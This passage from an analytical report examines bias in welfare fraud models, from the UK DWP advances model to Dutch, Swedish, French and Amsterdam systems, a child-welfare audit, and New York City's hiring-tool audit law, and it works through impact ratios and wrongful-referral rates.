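| Couples | 83 | 6 | 77 | 1.1 |

For non-UK nationals, precision is 0.97 × 30%, or 29.1%, so staff refuse 66 of the 227 referrals and approve 161. For people aged 55 to 65, precision is 0.58 × 30%, or 17.4%, so staff refuse 49 of the 280 referrals and approve 231.

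If *R* is a group's relative likelihood of referral, *k* its relative precision and *p* the comparison group's precision, then

relative rate of wrongful referrals = *R* × (1 − *kp*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

The assumed referral rate cancels out. The assumed precision makes little difference for non-UK nationals, whose ratio stays at about 2.3 whether precision is 10% or 50%. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratio is 2.9 at a precision of 10% and 4.0 at 50%, and it cannot fall below 2.8.

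Two results that the department found satisfactory look worse when counted this way. Claimants under 25 were about 1.5 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have a legitimate request held up. The model referred couples less often than single people, but a smaller share of those referrals were correct, so couples may have been wrongly referred slightly more often. This last result depends on the assumptions and reverses if less than about 21% of the referrals of single people were correct.

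The number of people affected is also uncertain. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, said that staff had refused about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. If the model's overall precision was 30%, it made about 23,000 referrals, of which roughly 16,000 were wrongful. If its precision was 10%, about 63,000 were wrongful. The department could resolve this by publishing the model's overall precision.

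### Why a refusal is an imperfect measure of fraud

All these calculations treat a caseworker's refusal as proof of fraud. But a caseworker may refuse an honest claimant who cannot produce the right document, or approve a fraudster with convincing papers.

Suppose that 10 of the 66 non-UK nationals refused in the example were honest, while every refusal in the comparison group was correct. The true precision for non-UK nationals would be 56 out of 227, or 25%, and their relative precision would be 0.82 instead of 0.97. Their relative rate of wrongful referrals would rise from 2.3 to 2.4. The ten would also have lost the advance altogether, which is worse than having it delayed.

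Hiding the model's score from caseworkers is a sensible precaution, and it makes the department's figures more credible because staff do not know which requests the model scored as high-risk. But staff may still have their own prejudices or find foreign documents harder to check. The department could have a second caseworker independently review a sample of refusals, but it does not report doing so.

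The department also notes that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Someone who invents an identity may also invent an age or nationality, so a refused request from a "non-UK national aged 60" may not come from such a person. It is therefore wrong to treat the refusals as evidence about which groups commit fraud. False details matter less for wrongful referrals, because most of the people whom staff approve are presumably who they say they are.

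### Race, sex and disability

The department measured only one of the nine protected characteristics, age. It had every claimant's date of birth, but for other characteristics it relied on optional questions in the Universal Credit application. It analyses these answers only if at least 70% of claimants give an answer other than "prefer not to say". Among the claimants the model referred, the share was below 70%, so the department left the data out.

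Concern about missing answers is justified. Suppose 600 of 1,000 referred claimants state their ethnicity, and 150 of them are Black. That is 25% of those who answered, but the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 400 is Black, to 55%, if all of them are. With a 70% response rate and 175 Black claimants among the 700 who answered, the true share could still be anywhere from 17.5% to 47.5%. The department publishes no result when responses fall below its response-rate threshold, and above it publishes a result without a range to show this uncertainty.

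Fraudsters may also be less likely than honest claimants to fill in an optional questionnaire. If so, the response rate could be higher among the claimants staff approved, who matter most in a count of wrongful referrals. The department did not give a separate rate for this group.

The gap has grown, by the department's own account. In his 2023 letter, Schofield said the department was using three protected characteristics and would add more as it encouraged claimants to answer the questions. The 2024 analysis treated disability, marital status and nationality as protected characteristics. By 2025 the department had reclassified all three. It reasonably pointed out that a reported illness may not amount to a disability and that a couple may not be married. It also said that the results could not serve as proxies for any protected characteristic.

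The department found a ratio of 2.27 for nationality but put it under a heading for characteristics that the law does not protect. This is misleading, because the *Equality Act 2010* defines race to include nationality.

The assessment contains nothing on ethnicity or sex, or on combinations such as older women. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, said the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then treated this as an excuse. "Untestable" is too strong, given what the department learned about age and nationality. But the equality duty requires reasonable steps to fill such gaps, and the department had asked claimants voluntary questions for more than two years without filling them.

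### Whether the concerns are minimal

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on legitimate claimants". In the same document, it said the evidence on older claimants suggested that the model was not working as well as expected. It defended the overall conclusion on three main grounds.

The first was that a human makes every decision. This should prevent many wrongful refusals, but it cannot prevent wrongful referrals, because the review happens after the referral. Being reviewed is itself a disadvantage for an honest claimant. The National Audit Office pointed out that people the model refers have to find and provide additional evidence, and that this burden falls disproportionately on the groups it refers too often.

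The department also found that, at the median, it paid unflagged requests on the same day and approved high-risk requests a day later, the same delay as for requests caught by its other fraud checks. This is its best evidence, and a wrongful referral that delays payment by a day is much less serious than losing a benefit for months. But the median would be one day whether the slowest 40% of claimants waited two days or two weeks. The department did not publish the longest delays or compare delays between groups, and the median leaves out honest people whom staff refused.

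Its third argument, that the model is about three times as effective as random selection, is harder to interpret. The department says it compared high-risk requests with a sample that was half high-risk and half low-risk requests. Taken literally, that comparison could not give a figure above 2, because even if no low-risk request were fraudulent, the mixed sample would have half the fraud rate of the high-risk requests. The department reported 2.9, so it presumably weighted the sample to represent all requests, but it does not explain how.

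The model could be weak even if the figure of 2.9 is correct. Suppose it scores 100,000 requests and refers 1,000, of which staff refuse 150. Staff also refuse 50 of 1,000 low-risk requests chosen at random. That implies about 4,950 fraudulent requests among the 99,000 that the model did not refer, and 5,100 in total. The model's precision is 15%, which is 2.9 times the overall fraud rate of 5.1%. Yet it has found only 3% of the fraud, and 85% of its referrals are wrongful.

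The model's advantage over random selection must also be smaller for some groups. If precision in the comparison groups is close to the model's average, a referral of someone aged 55 to 65 is only about 1.7 times as likely to be correct as a random choice from all requests. For couples the figure is about 0.7, so the department might do better by picking requests at random. These estimates are rough, but the department could calculate exact ones by breaking down its random sample by group, if the sample is large enough.

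According to Schofield, the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, although the department's controls as a whole prevented far more fraud. The department has no separate estimate of what the model cost to build and run. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. The department replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call".

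In an indirect discrimination claim, the department would have to justify the model against realistic alternatives. It considered and rejected two extremes, doing nothing and demanding full evidence from everyone. A more relevant alternative is a version of the model that refers fewer honest older people and foreign nationals while finding a similar amount of fraud. The department plainly thought this might be possible, since it promised to retrain the model for this purpose. "Minimal concerns" is a defensible description of a typical one-day delay, but a poor one of the disparities. The department had too little evidence to draw any conclusions about race or sex.

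Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* called for the department to pause any model with unexplained disparities. It said the department scored almost a million requests a year. A pause would protect honest claimants but let some fraud through unless other checks caught it. Given savings of under £2 million a year, the department could probably have afforded to suspend referrals of people aged 55 and over until it had retrained the model.

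### Retraining and the 2026 follow-up

The department said in July 2025 that it would retrain the model and then measure the disparities again. In its register entry, published that December, it says it retrains the model whenever performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. Had that rule applied in February 2024, that month's analysis would have triggered a retraining. The entry gives no retraining date or new results. It repeats the "minimal concerns" conclusion, and the department withheld 17 of its fields, including how much data was behind the model and how complete and representative it was.

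In April 2026 Trendall reported that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. The department's permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). A retrained model could find more fraud while still referring honest claimants of 60 three times as often as those of 40, so the results have to include both the fraud found and the rate at which honest claimants are referred, for each group.

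The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain after Brexit, reached a more favourable view and closed its inquiry in August without further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). After officials showed it classified information, the authority was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is useful evidence against direct discrimination but not against indirect discrimination, and the department's own figures showed a twofold disparity. Those figures cover all foreign nationals, so EU citizens might have fared better than average, but the authority published no separate figures for them.

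In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of these numbers. The department said it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model falls outside that wording because it refers requests to caseworkers, not to fraud investigators. The department could have given Spencer the published ratios for 2024–25 and any newer ones.

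The department is meanwhile testing AI on a larger group of people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that a new model would help choose existing claims for review and that staff would make all the decisions. These reviews can do more harm than a check on an advance because the department can suspend claimants' payments if they don't send in evidence within two weeks.

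Simple rules have selected most of these claims until now. The National Audit Office reported that staff found errors in 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25. Staff found errors in 24% of a separate random sample. The department says the two figures are hard to compare because the random exercise counts errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. To find out whether the new model selects claims better than chance, and for which groups, the department would need to review a random sample by the same standard and publish the results by group.

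## Who found the discrimination in welfare and child-protection systems

The British department itself measured the disparities in its advances model but published the figures only after pressure from Parliament. In most of the best-known cases abroad, people outside the agency found the problem, often many years after launch. Early assessment had little chance to help in several of these cases, because EU law has required data protection impact assessments for high-risk systems only since May 2018, and by then national agencies in the Netherlands, Sweden and France were already using the models described below. Amsterdam's welfare model came later, and the city tested it for bias before using it.

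### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority helps parents pay for childcare. From 2013 it used a model to choose which applications staff should check by hand. The model learned from past correct and incorrect applications and combined a few dozen indicators into a score from 0 to 1. The indicators included the distance between home and nursery and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A high score could delay payment while a parent gathered documents.

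The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip about this in April 2017. In July, the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of its benefits office conceded that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete. Investigators then obtained the model's scorecards, which list the points for each indicator. The regulator's 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found that the model had used the citizenship indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013.

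The regulator concluded that this was discriminatory. A foreign parent's entitlement depends on living lawfully in the country, which the model did not account for. *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline by the law firm Holla, dates the resulting €2.75 million fine to December 2021. The fine also covered other unlawful uses of nationality data.

By then the tax authority had dropped the indicator because, when it retrained the model in 2018, citizenship no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. Equality was not the reason, and the authority might well have kept the indicator if it had still improved the predictions.

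The regulator could read the scorecards to establish that the model used nationality directly, but measuring the effect on parents took until September 2022, nine years after the model launched. Dozens of parents had complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), which used its legal powers to demand records on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018. The institute published its results in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022).

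The benefits office held no data on ethnicity, as the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The institute instead combined nationality, date of birth and the date the state issued each person's citizen number, which helped to identify recent migrants. This method probably counted many Dutch-born children of migrants as Dutch in origin, but it still revealed large disparities. The table shows what share of 527,838 recipients the tax authority selected for each kind of check in 2014.

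| Kind of check | Dutch origin | Foreign origin | Relative likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.2 |
| Rule for large, high-risk claims | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.5 |
| Organised-fraud team | 0.07% | 1.05% | 15 |
| Largest checking programme | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.6 |
| Any of these | 11.03% | 21.38% | 1.9 |

The disparity was twofold in the last row, eightfold in the model and even larger in the work of the organised-fraud team, so an analyst who checked only the last row or only the model would have missed a larger disparity elsewhere. In 2018 the model was still 5.7 times as likely to select people of foreign origin.

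Removing the citizenship indicator would probably not have ended the discrimination. The model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. Yet in 2014 it selected 1.43% of people with dual nationality and 0.43% of those without, so other indicators seem to have correlated with origin too.

These are selection rates. The institute did not measure how many of the selected applications were wrong, so some of the disparity could reflect a real difference in errors. Parents did not have to rule this out, because Dutch law shifts the burden of proof to the other side once someone presents facts that suggest discrimination. The institute decided that its figures created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the tax authority would have to rebut in each parent's case.

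Much of the harm came after the checks. Between 2012 and 2019, the tax authority automatically recorded "intent or gross negligence" against parents who owed more than a set amount and refused them an affordable repayment plan. A later sample suggested that 94% of these labels were wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

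The tax authority has stopped using the model, but the regulator is still pressing it about similar tools. In August 2025 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked it for a plan to investigate the risk of discrimination in its automated selection and to check again periodically. The human rights institute replaced its guidance on risk profiling in January 2025, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beslisnota reactie toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025). The new guidance allows no justification for a profile that directly distinguishes by race.

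### Student grants, Swedish parents and French families

A second Dutch agency, DUO, paid larger grants to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to help decide whose living arrangements to check, sometimes with a home visit. The profile gave more points to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. It did not include ethnicity, but students with a migration background more often had these characteristics.

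Journalists from Investico, the broadcaster NOS and a higher-education news agency exposed the pattern in June 2023. They asked lawyers who had defended students in these cases about their clients, nearly all of whom had a migration background. Lawyers' clients are not a random sample, so this could not show how much more often DUO selected such students, but it led the education ministry to commission the accounting firm PwC to investigate. After PwC reported in March 2024, the minister apologised for indirect discrimination. That November the government promised about €61 million to more than 10,000 students.

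An official finding of unequal treatment may not stop an agency from using a model, as happened in Sweden. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to flag claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2018 the state inspectorate for social insurance concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model. In November 2024 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of the inspectorate's data on about 6,000 people selected in 2017. They found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree.

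The French family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households for the risk of overpayment. Campaigners at La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for earlier versions of the score and published it in 2023. Low income, unemployment and receiving a disability benefit while working could all raise a household's score. CNAF confirmed it had never audited the model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Campaigners have taken the agency to court. The code shows which characteristics raise a score, but the campaigners would need outcome data to show how many honest disabled people the agency investigated.

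### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and it predicted it would save €2.4 million a year.

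The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. It flagged an application for investigation if the score was above 0.56.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment. The city's data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project's plan.

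Amsterdam's Participation Council, which had up to 15 members and represented benefit recipients, advised the city in March 2022 to stop developing a model to detect fraudulent benefit applications. It argued that fraud, at only about 3% of applications, was too small a problem to justify interfering with fundamental rights. It also objected to the model's use of age. The developers continued with the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they removed potentially discriminatory variables in response to the council's advice.

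#### The test before the pilot

The city then ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

How bad the bias looked depended on the measure. The table uses figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the city's first model.

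| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% | 1.10 |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This was a more protective choice than precision, since the model looked slightly better for non-Dutch applicants on precision. But it would still have left honest non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than honest Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing worth investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, an honest non-Dutch applicant would have faced a 34% chance of a flag, compared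 with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing them. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 were worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 were. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 gives both groups a weighted total of about 50 cases worth investigating. The 60 Western cases not worth investigating count as 0.83 each and the 40 such non-Western cases as 1.25, so these also total about 50 per group. In the weighted data, origin no longer predicts whether an application is worth investigating, which makes characteristics that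 stand in for origin less useful for prediction.

This reweighting almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. The city had not checked whether its model treated parents differently. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by origin could still leave particular groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

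#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In spring and summer 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model's bias had changed direction, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

No one has established why. The training data differed from ordinary applications because more than half of the cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low, which would explain too many wrongful flags but not why they fell on different groups.

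Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the p-value would be about 0.16, which is weak evidence of a real difference. If it had wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the p-value would be about 0.03. The city called its bias analysis inconclusive, which is reasonable for a pilot this small.

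Accounts of the model's performance conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse had detailed results from the city, broken down by group, so its account is probably more reliable. Lighthouse also says the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no direct comparison, but in the Pulitzer Center version of the story, a human reviewed the same applications.

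The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 De Zwart recommended ending the pilot. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, ended it because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council backed his decision in April 2024.

This is the strongest case here for combining assessment with a limited trial. The city found bias before the model affected anyone, tried to fix it, tested the repaired version on a limited number of people and stopped when the results were poor. It did so within months, while the Dutch tax authority used its childcare model for years. The city found the problems mostly through measurement. The officials and consultants who reviewed the plan had approved it, and in September 2025, two years after the pilot, the city still stated in its register that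 the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, although it did not fully record staff time. Applicants flagged in the pilot could also face a real investigation. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that councillors learned about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. She and a colleague thought the money might have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

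Stopping the model did not end the discrimination either, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but repeatedly postponed it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to the old process was itself a decision. It is better to compare a new model with the process it would replace. Amsterdam showed that it had no good evidence for continuing with the model, but it never showed that stopping was fairer.

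### The unpublished child-welfare audit

A good audit can find serious problems and still have no visible effect. Between 2019 and 2020 Eticas, the firm that later audited Barcelona's employment agency, examined a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. An international institution that had funded the model prompted the audit, and the ministry responsible for families received the report in March 2020. Neither the institution nor the ministry published it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) described the findings six years later without naming the country.

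The model used 280 variables from seven official sources, in a dataset of 3.9 million children. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, suggesting alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores. The score predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from their family, but staff understood it as a measure of the child's vulnerability. The developers had tried five outcomes and chosen the one that the model could predict best. A child whose abuse the authorities never discovered would count as a child without a problem.

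The developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94. This measures how well a model ranks people across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. At the threshold in use, the model detected 73% of the children who were later separated. About 3 in 1,000 children were separated, so among 100,000 children the model would find 219 of the 300 who were separated. It would flag 5,000 children in total, so only about 4% of its alerts would be followed by separation. Many of the other flagged children might still have needed help, but a caseworker who heard "94%" would have had the wrong idea of how often an alert was followed by separation.

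The auditors also compared predictions between groups:

- **Nationality.** The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children had no national identity number, so the data probably contained too little about them.
- **Indigenous children.** They received higher predicted risk than other children, with disparity ratios of 1.0 and 0.78, although the developers had deliberately left Indigenous status out of the model.
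- **Family history.** Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.

An alert could bring a family support or unwelcome scrutiny, so foreign children might be harmed by being flagged too rarely, and Indigenous children by being flagged too often. The published ratios don't show whether either happened, because they compare predictions, not error rates. The auditors recommended measuring how well the model worked for each group, and recording migrant and Indigenous status only for that purpose.

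The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents. Both groups had been excluded by the developers from its training and test data, so nobody could tell from the developers' tests whether the model worked for either group.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations. Because they could not name the system, outsiders cannot check their account or ask the ministry what it changed. They also have an interest in promoting audits, but their findings are specific and include figures that a company trying to reassure its clients would leave out.

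### Cases that never become public

The table compares when and how people found the problems. The launch dates for the Swedish and French models are approximate.

| System | Assessment before launch | Who found the problem | When | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | EU law did not yet require one | Data protection regulator, then human rights institute | 7 and 9 years after launch | Scorecards, then records of all recipients | Fine; tax authority had to rebut a presumption of discrimination |
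| Dutch student grants | EU law did not yet require one | Journalists | 11 years after launch | Lawyers' cases | Apology and repayments |
| Swedish parental benefit | EU law did not yet require one | State inspectorate | About 5 years after launch | Records of selected claimants | Agency rejected the finding; journalists revived it in 2024 |
| French family benefits | EU law did not yet require one | Campaigners | About 13 years after launch | Source code | Court challenge |
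| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Several assessments and a bias test | The city | Before the pilot, then during it | Re-examined applications, then pilot results | City corrected the model, then stopped it |
| Latin American child welfare | Not public | Auditors working for the ministry | While in use | Data on 3.9 million children | No published report or known correction |

The table lists known scandals, which are a selected sample, so it does not show that assessments usually fail. The sample can miss projects that an assessment stopped, because those projects have no victims for journalists to interview. Public registers can miss them too.

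Publicly known cases can make assessments look much less effective than they are. Suppose 100 planned systems would discriminate, and assessments stop 60 of them. The public hears about three of those 60. The other 40 go live, and journalists or regulators expose ten. The public then knows of 13 cases, and the assessment failed in ten of them (77%), even though assessments stopped 60% of the discriminatory systems.

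The same example includes 30 live systems that nobody has exposed, so the count of scandals also understates the harm. The child-welfare model was effectively one of these until 2026. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 independent audits of working AI systems published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The scarcity of published findings there is very weak evidence of how many of those systems discriminate.

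Where a system operates also affects how likely we are to hear about it. The Netherlands has three cases in the table, perhaps partly because the childcare scandal made regulators, journalists and politicians look harder. Amsterdam immediately complied with Lighthouse Reports' request for material, after Lighthouse had spent more than a year trying to get similar material elsewhere.

Organisations have abandoned some systems for reasons other than discrimination. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard abandoned a welfare fraud algorithm after the research institute TNO found that it could produce different results from the same input, as a minister told the Tweede Kamer (2021). That defect was reason enough to stop, whether or not the errors affected one group more than others. To estimate how often assessments prevent discrimination, researchers would need a list of all the systems that organisations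 considered, including the ones they abandoned and why they abandoned them.

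## What compulsory bias audits of hiring tools have found

A law that made every organisation test its system and publish the results would give a fairer sample than a list of scandals. New York City has come closest to such a law, for hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use certain tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

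### Who needs an audit

The law applies when an employer or employment agency screens applicants for jobs or promotions in the city with software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend people. It places no duty on suppliers, although most employers lease these tools from them.

The city's rules narrow this considerably. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, needs an audit. If it changes those weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, it doesn't, though the software is the same and applicants would hardly notice the difference.

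The auditor cannot have helped to make, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or supplier. The employer must post a summary on its website that includes the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city that it will do so and list the characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer can refuse the request unless another law requires one.

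The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### Calculating an impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which goes further than most of the British tests of welfare and police systems. The table shows seven of the 14 combined groups in an example from the city's rules, in which a tool screens résumés.

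| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

For Black men, the ratio is (95 ÷ 226) ÷ (215 ÷ 412), or 0.81. Combining race and sex reveals a larger disparity than looking at either alone, since the ratio of women to men is 0.98 and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84.

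Only Native American women have a ratio below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. The evidence of a real difference is much stronger for Black men, who pass the rule. In comparisons with white men, the p-value is about 0.01 for Black men and 0.37 for Native American women, without correcting for the number of groups compared. The rules do not require auditors to test for significance, so a reader who looks only for ratios below 0.80 would miss the stronger evidence about Black men.

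That one low ratio might not appear in the summary. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Native American women are 0.7% of the applicants in this example. The summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for an excluded group, so a determined reader could work out the ratio, though most job applicants presumably would not.

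When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then divides it by the highest share of any group. This ratio can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

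### What the audit can miss

Auditors can pool data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool selects half of each group. At the tenth, it selects half of the men and 30% of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.60 at the tenth employer but 0.96 in the pooled data, and all ten employers can publish the pooled figure. Pooling also hid racial disparities in real data in the Stanford research on 4 million applications.

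An employer with too little live data for a statistically significant audit may use test data instead, if the summary explains where the data came from. Test data is reasonable for a new tool, but it shows little about how the tool treats the employer's own applicants. Missing information can also weaken an audit of live data. In the résumé example, the tool assessed another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, about 9% of the total. The auditor must report that number, but the rules set no upper limit.

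The audit required by the New York law does not cover age or disability. This is a serious omission, because the audit would not have measured the bias at issue in the first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias. In that 2023 settlement, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. The case was brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

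Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. The city's rules include a second example, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Ten of its 14 combined groups have ratios below 0.80, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish these results and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. There is a case for not setting a minimum, since a low ratio can reflect differences in applicants' qualifications and the groups in this example are tiny. But the law does not require employers to explain even alarming results.

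### The search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked everything the students found, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

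| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The figure for employers generally may have been lower, because the researchers had added employers already known to have posted an audit to the list from which they drew their sample. On the other hand, the list consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent by email.

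The other 95% may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, while others may have decided that theirs did not count for enough in their decisions for the law to apply. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but outsiders cannot check this. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of either compliance or a violation.

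The published results were very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Employers left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these concerned Indigenous people. One audit, of the property company Lendlease, gave no ratios by race.

These figures are poor evidence that hiring tools treat groups equally, because employers chose whether to publish. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people who work in the auditing industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditing firms had clients who paid for an audit, then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search. Auditors may remember the worst tools best, and their recollections are not a measured rate, but they are describing results that employers had a reason to hide.

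A later count was similarly low. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that a crowd-sourced tracker had found 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which had since removed them.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

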